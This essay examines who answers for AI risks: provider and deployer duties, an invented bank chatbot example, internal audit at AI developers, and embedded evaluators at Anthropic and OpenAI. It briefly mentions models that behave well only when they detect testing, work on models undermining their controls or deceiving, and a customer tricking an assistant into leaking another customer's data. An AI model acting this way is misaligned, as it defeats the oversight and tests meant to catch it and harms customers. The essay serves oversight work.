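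The line between provider and deployer isn't always clear. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or puts its own name on one, can take on the provider's duties. A bank that builds an assistant on another company's general-purpose model may be both the provider and the deployer of the assistant, while the model's developer is the provider of the model. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to give documentation to companies that build those models into their own systems. This should help with the information problem, but general documentation won't show how a model handles a particular bank's mortgage terms.

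Both companies therefore have duties. This answers the reasonable objection that the developer would have less reason to fix faults only it can fix if the deployer bore all the risk. Even when the developer has a legal duty, the deployer still has to decide whether the model is good enough for its own customers.

### A bank puts a model into customer service

Aldwick Bank and the numbers in this example are invented. Aldwick uses a general-purpose model to answer customers' questions online. The model handles 40,000 conversations a month, 800 of them about the charge for repaying a mortgage early. Before launch, Aldwick's validators asked 500 questions about that charge, each in several wordings, and compared the replies with those of experienced staff. The model got five wrong. The head of customer service accepted that 1% error rate.

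In June the developer replaces the model with a newer version that does better on almost every general test but worse on Aldwick's mortgages. The error rate rises to 6%, so about 48 customers a month get a wrong answer, up from eight. If a quarter of the extra 40 repay their mortgages because of the error, and each faces an unexpected charge of £3,000, customers lose £30,000 a month.

Everyone at Aldwick has a reason for missing the wrong answer. The vendor manager got an email about the update, but her job is to check the price, the hours of service and the data protection terms. The validators approved the old version and aren't due to look again until March. The head of customer service sees shorter waiting times, and complaints haven't risen because most customers don't know yet that the answer was wrong. The developer has never seen Aldwick's mortgage terms.

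| Role | What this person or company answers for | What they need from the others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Head of customer service | Harm to customers from wrong answers; what the assistant may be used for; accepting the remaining risk, within her authority | Test results in terms she can understand |
| Validation team | The quality of its tests and the limits it sets | Warning of updates, and access to test the new version |
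| Vendor manager | Getting and enforcing the right contract terms; the plan for losing the supplier | A list from the validators of what they need to know |
| Model developer | Faults in the model itself; accurate statements about its tests and limits; dangers that no customer could test for | Reports of failures from the banks that use it |

Checking a random sample of conversations wouldn't help Aldwick much. Wrong answers about the charge now make up 0.12% of all conversations, so a sample of 200 has about a 21% chance of containing at least one. Asking the same 500 questions again would produce about 30 wrong answers, up from five, an increase that would be easy to notice.

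The validators can do that in time only if they know the update is coming. Aldwick's contract should require notice of changes and let the bank stay on the old version while it tests the new one. The validators can't do their job without these terms, though the vendor manager may see them as a technical detail. If the developer won't agree, the head of customer service could have staff answer questions about mortgage charges and use the assistant only for questions about opening hours and lost cards.

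A person could also approve every answer before it goes out, but at two minutes each this would take about 1,300 hours a month, the work of eight or nine full-time employees. That would defeat much of the purpose of the assistant. Approving only the answers in the 800 conversations about early repayment might still make sense, as it would take about 27 hours.

### Risks that fall between the roles

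Updates are only one of the risks that Aldwick could leave without an owner.

| Risk | Why each side leaves it to another | Who should own it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An update makes answers worse | The developer tested it in general; the bank tested the old version | Head of customer service |
| Staff start using the assistant to advise people in debt | Nobody thinks of it as a new product | Head of customer service, after a new review |
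| Someone tricks the assistant into revealing another customer's data | The developer blames the bank's access settings; the bank blames the model | Head of customer service for the bank's data; the developer for reducing the weakness |
| The developer withdraws the model | The vendor manager assumes that staff can take over, but the bank has cut their jobs | Head of customer service, using the vendor manager's plan |
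| Many banks depend on the same faulty model | Each bank sees only its own customers | No single bank can |

The head of customer service appears in most of the rows because she decides how Aldwick uses the assistant. She doesn't have to repair the model herself, but she needs the authority to switch the assistant off and a budget for staff to take over its work.

A company with 30 employees has no validation team or vendor manager. The 2011 guidance let small banks that relied on vendors' models do without their own technical staff, but they still had to make sure a model suited their purpose. When a bank hired outsiders to validate a model, someone at the bank had to be able to understand and evaluate the results. A small company could likewise name one manager as the owner, pay an outsider to test the product on questions from the company's customers, and use it only for tasks where a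 wrong answer is easy to correct. The manager shouldn't choose a tester who also sells the product.

Aldwick cannot fix the last risk in the table. In the 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, the three most common model suppliers made up 44% of all the model suppliers that firms named. A bad update from one of them could mislead customers at dozens of banks in the same week, even if every bank had tested the earlier version carefully. Only someone who can see across the industry can spot that. The AI Consortium, a group of regulators and firms that the Bank and the FCA set up in 2025, is studying the danger of relying on a few suppliers. Until someone is responsible for dealing with it, a bank can limit its own share of the damage by keeping enough trained staff to answer the phones.

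## Who checks that the separation is real?

A company can name an owner for every risk, give its safety team the power to delay a release, and still operate as it did before. The product head may approve everything she is sent, and the safety team may have stopped objecting. Neither is likely to report this, because each would be reporting its own failure. In banks, internal auditors check whether the separation works in practice.

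*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) explains how internal audit differs from a risk function. The chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust that report. Directors need both because they depend on executives for information. Suppose a safety team reports that a filter blocks 96% of attacks. The team can't credibly investigate itself, so an auditor would find out who ran the test, whether anyone left out attacks that had succeeded, and whether the release lead saw the result before she set the launch date.

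### Does internal audit work?

Researchers have studied internal audit more than the three lines model as a whole. Schuett cites studies that link internal audit with better financial performance, stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention. A 2020 study by Carcello and colleagues found that internal audit was associated with a decline in perceived risk, but a manager who has just been through an audit may feel safer even if the actual risk hasn't changed. The other findings are also associations, and they may arise partly because well-run companies are more likely to pay for good auditors.

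Internal audit can fail, as it did at two banks. Wells Fargo's auditors relied too heavily on documents, while Commonwealth Bank's warned repeatedly about a problem that no one took ownership of. Correct audit findings achieve little unless the board makes someone act on them. Auditors also tend to review a risk after its owner has taken it, which is a serious drawback when a single release could do irreversible harm.

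### The case for auditors at AI developers

Schuett mainly argues that a developer's safety tests can mislead in ways that few people inside the company have a reason to look for. The company may not test for some dangerous ability. Results from the laboratory may not carry over to real use. The people who build a model often test it during training, and they want to release it. A model might also behave well only because it detects that it is being tested.

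Schuett suggests how an auditor could address each problem. The auditor could examine how the company chose its tests and ask what other developers run. She could try to predict later test results from earlier ones, which would show decision-makers how much to rely on the results. She could oversee the meetings where staff interpret the results, and challenge biased readings. If she had the technical skill, she could test for deception herself.

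The last two suggestions would turn the auditor into an overseer. If she joins the argument about a test result, she can't later give the board an independent opinion on whether the safety team argued hard enough. She would do better to watch without taking part, or to read the minutes.

An internal auditor could also check whether the company follows its own safety framework. Pausing a release is so expensive that staff have a strong incentive to find the safeguards adequate, and they may treat the required checks as a formality. Schuett would also let worried employees take their concerns to internal audit, though he concedes that this isn't one of its typical roles. Internal auditors don't answer to the research lead who wants to release the model, and they work inside the company, so sensitive information stays there.

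Schuett accepts that auditors would slow down releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws that added weeks or months. He argues that delay can still be in a company's own interest, and gives the example of Alphabet, which lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. But Alphabet's own shareholders bore that loss, so the company already had a good reason to prevent the mistakes, whereas auditors matter most for harms that fall on other people.

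Schuett also concedes that senior managers often find informal ways to influence formally independent auditors, and he recommends outside checks as well. Finding auditors with the right skills may be the hardest problem, because few people know both auditing and AI. He suggests training people from both fields.

### Designing the function

Schuett left open how a developer should set up such a team. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares the main options.

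| Choice | Option | Advantage | Drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What to audit | Models | Most direct evidence of danger | Expensive, and soon out of date |
| | Security, monitoring and incident response | Shows whether safeguards work in real use | Can't measure how dangerous the model is |
| | Decisions and oversight | Cheap, and findings stay valid longest | Can look sound while technical safeguards fail |
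| Who does it | Employees | Know the company and keep secrets inside | Outsiders may distrust them |
| | Employees with outside specialists | Combines inside knowledge with scarce skills | Can blur who is responsible for the findings |
| | An outside firm | Quick to set up, and looks independent | Has to receive secrets, and may also sell consultancy |
| How often | Yearly | Sustainable | Models and staff may have changed since |
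| | Two to four times a year | More current | Takes safety staff away from their work |
| | Continuously, by software | Finds problems almost at once | Someone has to check the software |

An audit of decisions and oversight is the cheapest kind of audit and the most relevant to separation. It covers who decided, what they knew and who disagreed. It relies mainly on interviews and documents, and its findings stay valid longer because reporting lines change less often than models do. Gomez and colleagues warn, however, that it can miss the actual state of the technology. The credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach, but it had not patched known vulnerabilities. An auditor can guard against missing such problems by following one release from its first safety test to the version that customers receive.

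This also weakens the objection that auditors would need to see dangerous secrets. To find out who approved a release, an auditor needs board minutes, incident records and candid interviews. She hardly needs the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which could enable a catastrophe if stolen. Some of what she collects could embarrass the company or reveal weak points to an attacker, so she would have to protect it. When an audit does require technical secrets, Gomez and colleagues suggest a *clean room*, a secure environment where auditors can examine material but can't copy it. If the company still refuses access, the auditors should say they can offer only limited assurance.

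Gomez and colleagues prefer an internal head of audit who can bring in outside specialists. A company can change this arrangement as it grows. Monzo, a British online bank, outsourced its internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024. A developer that recruits auditors from its own safety team would need a cooling-off period so that those auditors don't review safeguards they recently helped design.

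Companies normally audit their riskiest areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major AI releases at roughly 110 days, so three releases could come out between audits. A rapid review takes six to eight weeks, about half that gap. For reporting lines, a yearly audit is probably enough, along with a rapid review whenever the company reorganises its safety staff, as OpenAI did in July 2026.

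### Which developers have one?

As of 2024, Schuett had found no public evidence that any leading AI developer had an internal audit function. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues still saw little evidence that outside checks covered governance or compliance with safety frameworks. Microsoft is a partial exception, since its 2025 framework made its AI governance subject to its normal internal audit.

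Listed companies normally have an internal audit team, so Anthropic, which filed to sell shares to the public in 2026, can be expected to have one. But having a team wouldn't show that anyone audits its safety decisions, because internal auditors have traditionally concentrated on finance and could spend the whole year on revenue and contracts.

Anthropic's safety policy also commits the company to regular internal reviews of how it implements the policy, but doesn't specify who carries them out. The Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of implementation, so if the officer's staff did the reviews, they would be checking their own work.

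### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Developers have moved faster on outside checks. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic provides their equipment and workspace and can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

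Between August 12 and October 29, METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people held about 15 interviews at Anthropic and reviewed internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models. It published its estimate that the models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

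METR's estimate bears on whether Anthropic has crossed its policy's threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic decides itself. Crossing the threshold can make an outside review of a Risk Report compulsory. One way to cross it is for progress to double, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research. The definition has other conditions, so the estimate alone doesn't determine whether the threshold has been crossed, but it gives outsiders a reason to question the company's answer.

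METR also disagreed publicly with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risks from the models as of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review came out on November 5, nearly four months after July 15, so it could influence only later decisions.

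Readers can't examine much of the reasoning behind METR's estimate and have to take it on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely and say which findings depended on redacted material, which is a useful protection.

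### OpenAI's four assessors

In November OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will examine OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception and manipulation. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although some of the most serious risks may arise from that use.

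The best part of the agreement is that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings. Transluce can also take disputes directly to the committee. The committee has no visible staff of its own, so an assessor who reports to it does part of an internal auditor's job. Anthropic's policy has no equally clear rule. The chief executive and the scaling officer receive any outside comments on a draft Risk Report, but Anthropic lists only internal feedback among the documents they must pass to the board.

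Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes how six people spent four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the limits on its work.

Sam Altman had promised employee-level access in September, but Transluce says its access isn't comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers said the programme fell far short of the promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but welcomes the choice of assessors and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them.

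Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is sensible for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but it makes less sense for a finding about governance. If a company ignored a reviewer, it can't undo that before publication, but it could use the time to redraw its organisation chart.

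### Do any of these checks cover the division of roles?

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself. For example, testing only the finished model could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. By the same reasoning, somebody should examine who had the authority to stop the test and whether they knew about it. The published plans focus on models and the tests companies run on them.

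| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Anthropic's yearly procedural review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who pays? | No fee; Anthropic provides workspace, equipment and free use of its models | No fee; OpenAI provides workspace, devices and computing power | Anthropic commissions it; payment not stated |
| Who can redact? | Anthropic | OpenAI can request redactions | Not stated; no duty to publish |
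| What does it cover? | So far, the pace of AI research and Anthropic's assessment of that risk | OpenAI's tests of model behaviour | Whether Anthropic followed its main procedures |
| Does it cover the division of roles? | It could, but the November work did not | No | Partly |

The procedural review comes closest to checking the separation. A reviewer could check that both decision-makers approved a Risk Report and that the directors received the internal criticism. But because the scaling officer's role mixes ownership with oversight, the company could follow every procedure and still not separate the two.

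METR could take on a larger role. In September, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators who would verify that companies kept to their safety practices and commitments, which could include checking who reviewed what. That work would be different from measuring how fast models improve.

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. Because the audit will be a legal duty, a developer can't cancel it when an evaluator becomes inconvenient. But if auditors only compare a company's conduct with its own framework, they won't check whether the roles are separate at a company that never promised to separate them.

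### Are embedded evaluators like bank examiners?

Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the comparison fails because METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away.

Gyges is right about authority. APRA could order an inquiry into Commonwealth Bank and make it hold extra capital, and the OCC could ban Russ Anderson from banking. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything but, unlike a bank examiner, it can publish its findings. The Federal Reserve restricts access to confidential information from its bank supervision, so a worrying finding may never reach the public. Legal powers also don't guarantee prompt action, as the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank showed.

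The charge that outside reviewers are too close to AI companies is harder to judge. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. For formal reviews of its Risk Reports, Anthropic excludes reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or who are related to, in a relationship with or living with someone there. This rule would still allow reviewers with friends at the company, and friendship can make criticism awkward.

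This may get worse over time, as it can for audit firms and loan officers. An evaluator who called a risk low in August may be slow to see in December that it has grown. METR's public disagreement with Anthropic is evidence against capture so far, but METR's staff had been at Anthropic for less than three months.

Rotating evaluators might help, as rotating loan officers did. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could move evaluators between the two if each company trusted them not to share its secrets with the other. Skilled evaluators are scarce, so long gaps between postings would be hard to sustain.

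### What an auditor could ask for

An auditor who wants to know whether a separation is real should ask for records of specific decisions. Gomez and colleagues suggest looking for cases where the safety framework stopped or changed a release, and for releases that went ahead despite unresolved objections. The list below adds the points where the banks and AI companies in earlier cases went wrong.

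| Evidence | Sign of real separation | Sign of nominal separation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendations that managers overruled | A named person gave reasons, and the board heard about it | No record, or no reasons |
| Overdue conditions | Someone above the owner granted each extension | The owner granted her own |
| The safety lead's pay, appraisal and possible dismissal | The head of research or products has no say | The head of research or products decides |
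| Names on each safeguard and its review | Different people | The same people |
| Reviewers' requests for data | Quick answers, with refusals on record | Answers that arrived after the launch |
| The version tested and the version released | Identical | Different, with no new test |

The auditor can easily misread how often managers overrule a safety team. If the team made 40 recommendations in a year and managers accepted all of them, the managers may have listened carefully, or the team may have learned to recommend only what managers would accept. First drafts can help the auditor tell the difference. If a risk was rated "high" in the first draft and "medium" in the final version, she can ask who requested the change and what new evidence they had.

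METR reports in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that, for its earlier review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, it received a draft of the company's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. An auditor could compare such a draft with the final report to see which criticisms led to changes.

Overdue conditions are easier to interpret. If nine of a company's 30 conditions are overdue and the release lead extended all nine herself, she has been setting her own limits, regardless of the written policy. The board should also ask who sets the auditor's pay, because a chief executive who decides the auditor's bonus can influence what the auditor tells the directors.
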